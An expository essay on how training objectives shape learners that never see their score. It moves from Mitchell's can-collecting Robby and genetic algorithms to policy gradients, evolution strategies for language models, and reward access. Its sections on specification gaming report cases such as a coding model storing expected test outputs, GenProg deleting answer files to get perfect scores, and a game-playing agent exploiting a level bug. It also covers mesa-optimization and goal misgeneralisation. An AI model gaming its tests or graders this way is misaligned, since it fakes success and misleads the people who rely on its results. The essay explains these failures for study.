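# How an Objective Shapes a Learner That Never Has Access to It: Genetic Algorithms, Reward Shaping and What a Trained System Optimises

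## The designer's objective, the training signal and the learned mechanism

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out its behaviour by hand. Engineers choose a way to score behaviour, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the software to raise the scores. The software often has no access to the score. Robby, a simulated robot that collects empty soda cans on a grid, is a very simple example. A program scores Robby's work and uses the scores to produce better versions of the robot, but Robby never receives them as input.

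### The can-collecting robot

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell invented Robby the robot to teach genetic algorithms, which are training procedures modelled loosely on natural selection. Robby comes from chapter 9 of her book *Complexity: A Guided Tour*, and Marshall's *A Genetic Algorithm for Robby the Robot* turns that chapter into a programming exercise for students. Mitchell also lectures on Robby for Complexity Explorer, an online course site.

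Robby's *environment*, meaning everything the robot interacts with, is a walled room of ten squares by ten. Each square is empty or holds one can. Robby's sensors register only its own square and the adjacent squares to the north, south, east and west, and this reading is the *observation*. Robby then performs one of seven *actions*. It can move one square in any of the four directions, move in a random direction, stay put, or try to pick up a can.

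Picking up a can earns 10 points. Trying to pick one up from an empty square costs 1 point, and hitting a wall costs 5. Each of these numbers is a *reward*, which the program gives for a single step. An *episode* is one run, which for Robby means a fixed number of actions (100 in one version of the program) in a room with cans newly scattered at random. The *return* is the total reward over the episode. If Robby collects three cans, tries to pick up a can from an empty square once and hits a wall once, the return is 30 − 1 − 5 = 24. About half the squares hold a can at the start, so the highest possible return is around 500. Many other systems discount later rewards, so a point counts for less the later it arrives, but Robby's program adds all rewards at full value.

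A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Robby observes five squares, each with three possible contents, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible situations. Robby's policy is a table with one action for each situation. In another Complexity Explorer lecture, Mitchell writes this table as a list of 243 numbers from 0 to 6, each standing for an action. These are Robby's *parameters*, the numbers that training can change.

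To look up Robby's next action, one version of the program treats the five squares as the digits of a base-three number, with 0 for an empty square, 1 for a can and 2 for a wall. Suppose Robby stands on an empty square in the north-west corner, with a can to the east and an empty square to the south. In the order north, east, south, west and own square, the digits are 2, 1, 0, 2, 0. Then 2×81 + 1×27 + 0×9 + 2×3 + 0×1 = 195, and Robby performs the action at entry 195. The program keeps a running score in a separate variable, which the look-up does not use.

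Training needs two more parts. The *fitness function* scores a whole individual, or its whole history, and these scores determine which individuals the procedure copies. Robby's fitness function tries a table in many rooms, 20 in the version with 100 actions, and averages the returns. The *update rule* turns scores into changed parameters. Robby's update rule picks high-scoring tables as parents, joins the front of one table to the back of another, and replaces a few entries at random. There are 7²⁴³ possible tables, a 206-digit number and too many to try. Mitchell shows in a later Complexity Explorer lecture that the procedure nevertheless turns random tables, over many generations, into ones that clear nearly the whole room.

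This procedure evaluates a table only as a whole. In the textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth contrast it with *reinforcement learning* methods that learn after every action. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. The update rule in these methods can respond to a single good or bad move, whereas Robby's uses only the average over 20 rooms.

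### Three things called "the objective"

Someone could reasonably say that Robby's objective is a clean room, that it is a high score, or that a table of responses has no objective at all. These answers are about different things, and using the word "objective" for all of them causes a good deal of confusion.

The *designer's objective* is what the people who build the system want it to achieve, whether or not they can measure it. Here that is a clean room. The *training signal* is the number that the training process computes and uses to change or select learners. For Robby it is fitness, and in reinforcement learning it is the reward. The *learned mechanism* is the finished controller, considered apart from the process that produced it. It may not steer towards any outcome, but if it does, that outcome is its *learned aim*.

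A gap between the designer's objective and the training signal is hard to avoid, because a training procedure needs an explicit mathematical function. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the resulting specification problem: high-level human goals are difficult to express as such a function, so developers write down a *proxy*. A proxy tracks the real objective in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Its designers want the mug in the right place, reasonably soon, with nothing broken. They might write down a penalty for slowness, another for putting the mug in the wrong place, and an incentive to keep a certain distance from other objects.

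Robby's score is also a proxy, because it counts pick-ups instead of measuring how clean the room is. In Robby's world this makes little difference, because every pick-up permanently removes a can. But suppose the designer added an eighth action, putting a can back down. A robot that started on a can could then pick it up and drop it repeatedly for the whole episode. In 100 actions it would make 50 pick-ups and score 500 points, as much as a robot that cleared an average room completely, but the room would be no cleaner.

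The gap between the training signal and the learned aim is a separate issue. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on some criterion represented inside it. Like the cap, Robby is not an optimizer by this definition, because the genetic algorithm searches through the tables and Robby only looks up one entry and acts.

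An observer who watched a well-trained Robby go from can to can would probably still describe the robot as trying to collect them. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize its "behavioral objective". They concede that even a brick trivially has one, which is to behave like a brick. A learned aim requires more than a description of behaviour but less than an internal search. The mechanism must steer towards an outcome, though it could do so without comparing plans. Whether Robby's table qualifies depends on how strictly one defines "steer".

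Other authors divide the ground in nearly the same way, under their own names:

| | In Robby's case | Hubinger and colleagues | Rudner and Toner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective | A clean room | Intended goal | Ideal specification |
| Training signal | Points for pick-ups, minus penalties | Base objective | Design specification |
| Learned aim | Possibly none | Mesa-objective, if the system searches internally | No equivalent; their "revealed specification" is the observed behaviour |

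The standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between the last two rows. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto discuss their own can-collecting robot, which earns 1 point per can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. They call the learner the "agent" and informally describe its goal as maximizing the total reward it receives. This is a good way to define a problem, because it settles what counts as solving it, but it does not describe what is inside a particular solution. Robby also has the "goal" of a high score in this sense.

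### Neural networks and language models

A table works for Robby because there are only 243 situations to list. A small colour photograph, 100 pixels by 100, consists of 30,000 numbers, as Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, and nobody could write a table with an entry for every possible photograph. A *neural network* replaces the table with a long formula made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with another number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function that bends it or cuts it off. The result feeds units in the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. To train the network, engineers define a cost function J that is large when the network performs badly, and they reduce it by *gradient descent*. Hanada compares this to finding low ground in the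 dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. Each step changes every parameter θᵢ to θᵢ − ε ∂J/∂θᵢ, where ∂J/∂θᵢ measures how steeply the cost rises as that parameter grows, and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, because computing the cost over all of them would be slow. The procedure finds a low point, though not necessarily the lowest one. The finished network does not contain the cost function, just as Robby's table does not contain the score.

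A *language model* is a large neural network that predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls this the core idea behind systems like ChatGPT. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as its observation and the next token as its action. After a first phase of training on huge amounts of text, developers can continue with reinforcement learning and an automatic grader, a program that checks answers. In the procedure described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, the model produces 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each training step. The grader compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and runs the code written for a programming problem against a set of test cases. The simplest graders return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as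 in *ReSyn* (2026). The update rule then subtracts the average reward for all answers to the same question from each answer's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Gradient steps then make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the same scheme for models that work through tools, where the grader may score the result of running an answer instead of its text. The model does not have to read its grade at any point in this process, although it can get information about how the grader works in other ways.

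The three senses of "objective" also apply to a model trained to write code. The company training it wants programs that work. The grader computes whether a program passes certain tests. A program that stores the expected outputs for those tests would pass them all and be useless for anything else. This is an example of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. What the trained model steers towards, if anything, depends on billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand and that are much harder to interpret than a list of 243 actions.

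### Why the learned aim matters

Once training ends, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, a system's output no longer depends on the objective that selected it. In a new situation, only the learned mechanism determines what the system does. One could perhaps ignore this third sense if the system faced only situations it met in training, where the training signal has already shaped its behaviour.

Even Robby shows this in a small way. The robot never stands inside a wall, and in a square room ten squares wide no square has walls on two opposite sides, so only 128 of the 243 situations can occur. The other 115 entries have no effect on the score, so selection does not favour any action there and their contents are left to chance. In a corridor one square wide, the trained robot would start using some of these entries, and it might walk into the wall at every step. Robby's ability would break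 down there, but we would have no reason to say that the robot was pursuing a different goal.

A mechanism with a learned aim can fail differently. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the blue door or, just as skilfully, to the red objects. The same training signal could produce either agent, and the two would differ in what they had learned to steer towards.

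DeepMind (2022) calls the second outcome *goal misgeneralisation*. The system's abilities carry over to the new situation, but its goal does not carry over as the designers wanted, so it competently pursues the wrong thing. Unlike specification gaming, this can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly, as they did in the maze by rewarding the system for reaching doors.

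## How a genetic algorithm shapes a controller that never sees its score

Genetic algorithms can model evolving systems as well as solve problems, as Mitchell explains in *Genetic Algorithms* (1995). Robby's algorithm, which solves a problem, starts with a population of 200 random tables and replaces each generation with the offspring of its better members.

### One generation, step by step

The program first evaluates each table by its average score over many rooms. The cans lie in different places in each room, so a mediocre table can get lucky in one, and averaging reduces the effect of that luck. Dawson College's *Genetic Algorithms*, a set of teaching slides that follows Mitchell's book, specifies 200 actions in each of 100 rooms.

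The program then selects parents partly by chance. A table with higher fitness is more likely to be selected, and it can be selected many times.

Next, the program recombines the parents by cutting both their lists at the same random point. If the cut comes after entry 50, the child gets the first 50 entries from one parent and the last 193 from the other. The program then mutates the child, giving each entry a small chance of replacement. Fletcher (2010), in *Exploring Complexity In Science and Technology*, suggests a probability of 0.005 per entry, or about 1.2 replacements per child. The children replace their parents and the cycle starts again. Some versions carry over a few of the best tables unchanged.

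The program uses fitness only to choose parents. It picks the cut point and the mutations at random, regardless of whether they will produce a good table. Crossover and mutation supply new tables, and selection changes how common each kind of table is.

### How far selection moves a population

A *genotype* is the inherited description of an individual, which for Robby is the list of entries. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of three genotypes, with fitness 1, 2 and 3. Each leaves offspring in proportion to its fitness, and for now there is no recombination or mutation.

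| Genotype | Fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Mean fitness was 2. It is now 1 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/2 = 14/6, or about 2.33, so it has risen by 1/3.

The rise in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by the old mean. Here the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, was (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and dividing by the mean of 2 gives 1/3. The same holds for any population under proportional selection. If genotype i has share pᵢ and fitness wᵢ, and the mean fitness is w̄, its share becomes pᵢwᵢ/w̄. The new mean is therefore the average of w² divided by w̄. Subtracting the old mean leaves (average of w² − w̄²)/w̄, which is Var(w)/w̄.

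In a second round the shares become 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, and the mean rises by only 0.24, to 2.57. Further rounds bring the mean closer to 3 but never above it, because selection only changes how common existing genotypes are. A genotype with fitness 4 has to come from recombination or mutation.

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published a more general equation, which covers any measurable trait z:

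w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side is the change in the trait's average, multiplied by mean fitness. The covariance measures how far individuals with more of the trait also tend to have higher fitness. The last term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, weighted by the parent's fitness. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is the variance in fitness, which gives the result in the example above. If mutation makes each child 0.1 less fit than its parent on average, the last term reduces the first round's rise by 0.1, to about 0.23.

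A trait can correlate with fitness without contributing to it. Some entries in Robby's table are for situations that never occur. If only genotype C has "move north" in one of these entries, that instruction spreads with C, from 1/3 of the tables to 1/2. Philosophers would call this selection *of* the instruction without selection *for* it.

### Robby's evolved strategy

Before running the algorithm, Mitchell wrote a strategy by hand. In it, Robby picks up a can if there is one on its square. Otherwise it moves to an adjacent can, or in a random direction if it sees none. This sensible strategy scored 346 on average out of a possible 500 or so. The best evolved table scored 486, as Mitchell reports in a Complexity Explorer lecture.

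In another Complexity Explorer lecture, Mitchell follows a run from its first generation to its thousandth. The best table in the random first generation averaged −81, and in the room Mitchell shows, its robot repeatedly walked into a wall. By generation 10 the best score was 0, because the robot avoided every penalty by staying still. The best table scored about 240 by generation 200 and 492 by generation 1,000. Fitness stayed level for long stretches and then jumped. Selection exactly proportional to fitness could not have started from these scores, because a table with a negative score would need a negative share of the offspring. One version of the program avoids this problem by drawing 15 tables at random and making the best of them a parent, a method called tournament selection.

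Part of the improvement came from searching the room more systematically, and part came from using cans as an external memory, which surprised Mitchell. Suppose Robby is standing on a can, with another can one square to the west and another one square to the east. Under the hand-written strategy, Robby picks up the middle can, moves west and picks up the can there. The eastern can is now two squares away, out of sight, and Robby has no memory of it. Under the evolved strategy, Robby leaves the middle can where it is, moves west and picks up the can there. The middle can is still visible, so Robby returns to it, picks it up and can then see the can to the east.

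This habit developed from a fault. In generation 200 the robot also walked past cans, but indiscriminately, which wasted time. With later tables, it left cans behind only where this helped. Biologists call such a change in a trait's function *exaptation*. Mitchell had to compare the two strategies in many rooms to discover the trick, because it is hard to predict the robot's behaviour from a table of 243 numbers. She compares this to the human genome, where knowing the sequence is much less than knowing how it works.

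None of the 243 entries stands for the score, so a robot with 400 points and a robot with −50 would follow the same instruction in the same situation. If somebody reversed the scoring after training, so that Robby lost 10 points for every can, he would keep collecting cans as the finished table instructs. The scoring rule shaped the table only by affecting which earlier tables were copied, and tables that sent Robby into walls tended to leave fewer descendants.

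### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

The parameters of a neural network can change by tiny amounts, which allows a different kind of evolutionary search. *Evolution strategies* keep one set of parameters, try out many slightly disturbed copies, and move the original towards the disturbances that scored well. They rest on this formula:

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

Here θ is the list of parameters, and ε is a list of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. σ sets the size of the disturbance. F is the score a disturbed copy gets for its whole run, and J(θ) is the average of F over all possible disturbances. E means the average, and ∇J is the direction in which J rises most steeply.

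A case with one parameter shows why this works. Let σ be 0.1, and suppose the copy with ε = +1 scores 5.3 and the copy with ε = −1 scores 4.7. Multiplying each score by its ε and averaging cancels the part of the score that both copies share and leaves the effect of the disturbance, (5.3 − 4.7)/2 = 0.3. Dividing by σ gives the slope, 3.

Ordinary gradient descent has to differentiate the cost function. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula above without differentiating F. J averages F over points scattered around θ, and moving θ changes the probability of landing on each point. The derivation therefore differentiates the bell curve that gives these probabilities, whose shape is known, and multiplies the result by F. The program needs one final score per copy and no information about how the simulator or grader calculated it. This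 works even if F jumps, as it does in a pass-or-fail test. The slope of such a test is zero almost everywhere, but the average result over many disturbed copies changes smoothly with θ.

The formula is also closely related to the Price equation. Since ε averages zero, E[Fε] is the covariance between score and disturbance. Proportional selection among the disturbed copies would move their average parameters in the direction of this covariance.

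### Fine-tuning language models this way

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to train models with billions of parameters, a scale many researchers had thought it could not handle. They needed only 30 disturbed copies per step. The task was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a given set, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods. Both are *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of the model's own tokens. GRPO, which the DeepSeek-R1 procedure uses, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. Over seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, 21.4 with the better GRPO setting and 17.9 with PPO. Qiu and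 colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning runs separately for each model but used one fixed setting for evolution strategies.

Sarkar and colleagues made the method much faster by building each disturbance from small matrices. With the same hardware and time, their version reached 35% on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while GRPO reached 23%. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) modified this version and found significant gains over it in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

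Other comparisons are less favourable to evolution strategies. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found that they had only a small lead on Countdown with a newer model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods the same amount of computation and found that GRPO performed better.

| Accuracy on a single answer (%) | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
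|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Hoy and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Ba and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average of four mathematics tests | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |

In another of Ba and colleagues' tests, evolution strategies slightly lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score, from 60.1% to 59.6%. Taken together, these results give little reason to think that either method is generally better at producing one correct answer.

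Evolution strategies have a more consistent advantage when a model gets several attempts and needs only one to be correct. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, tested models of up to 32 billion parameters with up to 128 attempts per question. On school mathematics problems, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. They attribute this to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on a few successful answers and making other correct ones very rare. Ba and colleagues found the same pattern, but in their harder setting the gap at 32 attempts was less than one percentage point (78.9% against 78.0%).

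In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, evolution strategies also moved the model's parameters about 90 to 100 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. Most of that movement seems to be noise. When a parameter hardly affects the score, the random disturbances to it do not cancel completely, so it drifts. Hoy and colleagues calculate that the squared distance from this drift should be α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, d of about 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the predicted distance is roughly 87, and they measured 87.28. Selection similarly leaves the unreachable entries in Robby's table to chance.

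Researchers disagree about whether the drift does harm. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that models lost a significant part of their earlier abilities, and they blamed the large, widespread changes. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, though, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Ba and colleagues blame the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw on overfitting to a small training set. They could undo most of the small parameter changes and keep most of the improvement, which suggests that much of the drift makes little difference to the task in training, though it could still affect something nobody tested.

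### High scores for the wrong behaviour

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary experiments that surprised the people running them. In one from 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control networks of simulated creatures. Sims wanted them to walk or crawl, and defined fitness as average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Selection produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. To get anything like walking, Sims had to let the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

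GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs and counts how many tests each program passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program with a bug and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers in text files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, every program in the population then received a perfect score.

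In a third experiment, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that could change their connections during their own lifetime. They wanted selection to produce networks that learned which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation, so that inherited knowledge would be useless, and gave each network a reward or punishment whenever it ate something. Some networks did very well while ignoring most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could get everything right by refusing to eat after food and eating after poison. Randomising the order solved the problem. Unlike Robby, these networks received a reward as input while they acted, but selection still favoured a shortcut over the learning that the researchers wanted.

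Lehman and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection does not show how often such surprises happen. They believe, though, that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common surprise in the field. This gap can arise without a clever controller that has worked out the fitness function. A tall creature that falls over has no information about its speed score, and it may not be steering towards anything.

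Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are less prone to this problem than reinforcement learning. They trained a model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on the answer's length. GRPO sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty. They argue that a parameter setting scores well under this method only if slightly altered versions of it do too, so a trick that depends on exact parameter values would score badly. But some tricks still work after small changes to the parameters. Lehman and colleagues also describe a team at the University of Freiburg that used a simple evolution strategy to train a player for the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The player completed the first level in a way that stopped the game from moving on, and then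 collected points almost without limit. It scored nearly a million, when the previous record was about 24,000.

### What a single number leaves out

With Dawson College's settings and 200 tables, Robby performs 200 × 100 × 200 = 4 million actions per generation. Selection uses only 200 numbers, one total per table. If an otherwise excellent table has one bad entry that sends Robby into the north wall, the program subtracts 5 points at the moment of the crash. It could in principle identify the entry responsible, but the genetic algorithm keeps only the table's total.

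The entry can then improve only by chance. With Fletcher's mutation probability of 0.005 and seven possible actions, one child in 1,400 gets a particular replacement, or about one every seven generations. Recombination may bring in a better entry sooner. Until then, the bad entry spreads with the good ones around it.

A total score has an advantage when an action's benefit comes late. Leaving a can behind as a marker scores nothing at the time, so a rule based only on immediate reward would rate it below picking the can up. The total includes the extra can that Robby finds later. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes a similar contrast between reinforcing single actions and evaluating whole "patterns of life". Its training objective depends on how a model's direct answer fits with its answer about its own knowledge, which scoring each answer separately would not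 capture. Qiu and colleagues add that an evolution strategy draws its random disturbance once per run, whereas reinforcement learning samples at random for every token, so its estimates get noisier as answers get longer.

Reinforcement learning does not automatically solve the credit problem either. When a grader checks only the final answer, GRPO gives every token in that answer the same credit, including any mistakes the model made and later corrected. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this in models that carry out long tasks. It combines credit for the whole run with credit for individual steps, which is more precise but noisier, and varies the mixture from one decision to the next. On two test environments, this gave the highest average success rates of the methods compared. Even plain GRPO, however, uses the actions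 the system took on the way to its score, which a genetic algorithm ignores.

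## What reward does in reinforcement learning, and what counts as access to it

For each action in an episode, a policy-gradient method calculates how to change the parameters so that the action becomes more likely in that situation. The reward determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The reward plays no other part in the calculation, and the policy does not take it as an input.

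### Deriving the update

A policy with parameters θ gives each action a in each situation s a probability, π(a|s). The probability p(τ) of an episode τ is a product: the probability of the starting situation, times the probability the policy gives to each action in the run, times the probability that the environment responds to each action as it did. If R(τ) is the return from the episode, the policy's average return is

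J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

where the sum covers every possible episode. Training should change θ in the direction of the gradient ∇J. Changing θ makes an episode more or less likely but does not change what the episode is worth, so the gradient applies only to the probabilities:

∇J = Σ ∇p(τ) R(τ)

There are far too many possible episodes to add up, so the derivation uses a fact about logarithms. The derivative of log p is ∇p/p, and therefore ∇p = p ∇log p. Putting this into the sum gives

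∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)]

This is an average over the episodes that the policy itself produces, so a program can estimate it by running the policy a number of times. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum of separate terms. The terms for the starting situation and for the environment's responses do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows for language models. Only the policy's own terms survive:

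∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

This formula requires the derivative of the policy's log-probabilities, which the program can calculate, and the number R. It does not require a model of the environment or of how R was determined. Evolution strategies use the same fact about logarithms, but they randomise the parameters instead of the actions.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this family of methods the name REINFORCE. They change each weight w by

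Δw = α(r − b)e

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and e is the derivative, with respect to w, of the log-probability of the output the network just produced. The baseline b is a number the program subtracts from the reward, such as a running average of earlier rewards. Subtracting it does not change the average update, as long as b does not depend on the chosen action. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their derivatives add up to 0, and the extra term b E[∇log π] = b Σ ∇π is also 0. A good baseline also makes individual updates less noisy.

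*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that the same cancellation removes any reward that came before an action. Suppose Robby earns 10 points for a can at step 3, loses 5 by walking into a wall at step 40, and otherwise earns and loses nothing. The multiplier for the third action is 10 − 5 = 5, and for the fortieth it is −5. These multipliers are more precise than one total for the whole table, but the harmless moves at steps 4 to 39 also get −5, and such errors in credit take many episodes to average out.

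### One update in numbers

Consider the smallest possible case, a policy with two actions and nothing to observe. It stores one number for each action, h₁ and h₂, and gives the first action the probability

π(1) = e^h₁ / (e^h₁ + e^h₂)

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The derivative of log π(1) is 1 − π(1) = 0.5 with respect to h₁, and −π(2) = −0.5 with respect to h₂.

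The policy chooses the first action, which earns a reward of 1. The learning rate is 1 and there is no baseline. The program adds 1 × 1 × 0.5 to h₁ and 1 × 1 × (−0.5) to h₂, which makes them 0.5 and −0.5. This raises the first action's probability to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.88, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27.

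A single update depends on which action the policy happened to choose, but on average the updates follow the gradient of the average return. Suppose the second action always earns 0. Half the time the policy chooses the first action and h₁ rises by 0.5, and the other half h₁ doesn't change, so it rises by 0.25 on average. The average return is π(1), and its derivative with respect to h₁ is π(1)(1 − π(1)), which is also 0.25.

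The reward of 1 appeared in the line of the program that changed h₁ and h₂, and the policy stores no copy of it. Nobody could work out the reward from the new parameters either, because the program would have reached the same values, 0.5 and −0.5, if the policy had chosen the second action and received a penalty of 1.

Training a language model changes token probabilities in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward for an answer is the coefficient on the gradient for every token in it. The +1.73 and −0.58 that GRPO gave to correct and wrong answers in the earlier example are such coefficients.

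### Removing the reward after training

Suppose we stop the updates once the first action has a probability of 0.73, and then disconnect the reward. The policy still chooses the first action 73% of the time. It would do the same if that action now earned −1, because π(1) is computed only from h₁ and h₂.

If the updates keep running while the reward is always 0, the result depends on the algorithm. Under the plain rule, every change is multiplied by 0, so the policy stays the same. With a baseline of 1, left over from when every action earned a reward of 1, each action gets a multiplier of −1 and becomes less likely, at least until the running average catches up. In GRPO, every answer would equal the average of its group, so the reward would make none of them more or less likely. Robby's genetic algorithm would do worst. If all tables score the same, it picks parents at random, harmful mutations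 accumulate because nothing removes them, and the robot gradually loses its skill. A test of what the finished mechanism does by itself therefore has to stop the updates as well as the reward.

A frozen policy cannot respond to the reward, but its behaviour depends heavily on the reward it was trained on. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, call the return "trainer-side information", which the model need not receive. They trained models to identify a hidden target. At each step, a model could accept a penalty to use a tool that gave imperfect evidence, or stop and answer. The models received the same kinds of task description and tool results, but the training signal differed. Models trained on the final outcome behaved most like an ideal planner, which considers everything it might learn from later tools, while those trained on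 immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. The difference also appeared in a small pretrained language model, and it persisted when Wu and colleagues reworded the task.

### Degrees of access

Here, a mechanism has *access* to the training signal if the signal, or information about it, can influence the mechanism's choices while it acts. Such information includes estimates and descriptions of the signal. Influence that ended when training ended does not count as access. Access therefore comes in degrees, and the kinds of learner described next differ in how much they have.

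Robby's evolved table has no access to reward. A policy-gradient network is in nearly the same position, because reward influences it only through past updates. Those updates changed the same network repeatedly, whereas no table in Robby's population ever changed because of its own score. But neither receives reward as an input while it acts. Access can be easy to overlook, however. Many video games display the score on the screen, so a network that observes the whole screen also receives the score, whether or not anyone meant to supply it.

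*Q-learning* stores a number Q for each action in each situation. Q predicts the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards, and the learner normally takes the action with the highest Q. Unlike Q, h₁ and h₂ don't predict return. Adding 100 to both of them leaves the policy unchanged. Adding 100 to every Q also leaves the choices the same, but it makes the predictions badly wrong.

A frozen Q-learner does not change its behaviour when the reward disappears. If learning continues, its estimates adjust to the new rewards. Suppose Q is 1.0 for a lever that has always given a reward of 1, and 0.5 for another lever. The first lever then stops giving rewards, and each pull moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 0. The estimate is 0.53 after six pulls and 0.48 after seven, at which point the system switches levers.

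*Actor-critic* systems separate choosing from estimating. The actor is a policy, and the critic estimates the return that the policy can expect. The critic saves the program from having to run the current policy for many steps to see how things turn out, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains. A common version multiplies the actor's update by

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

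where V is the critic's estimate, s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Take Robby's habit of leaving a can behind as a marker, which earns nothing at the time. If the critic expects 40 more points before the move and 43 after it, and there is no discount, δ is 0 + 43 − 40 = 3, and the habit gets stronger. So the update can reinforce an action that has not earned any reward yet.

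The critic can be indispensable in training, but if it is a separate network, engineers can delete it afterwards and the actor will choose exactly as before. In many systems, though, the two share layers, so the actor may contain some of the information that the critic needed. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the word "critic" is also ambiguous. Reinforcement learning diagrams often show a critic in the environment that supplies the reward, which is different from the critic inside the learner that predicts it.

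A planner consults predictions of reward before each action. A planning version of Robby would have a map of the cans, a model of how it moves, and a reward model in the form of a table: 10 for a pick-up, −1 for a failed attempt and −5 for a wall. It would add up the predicted rewards along many possible routes and take the first step of the best one. Changing the table's entry for pick-ups from 10 to −10 would make Robby stop collecting cans at the next step, without any training. If the real scoring changed in the same way but the table didn't, Robby would keep collecting cans and lose points. The real reward affects the planner's choices only if something keeps the reward model up to date.

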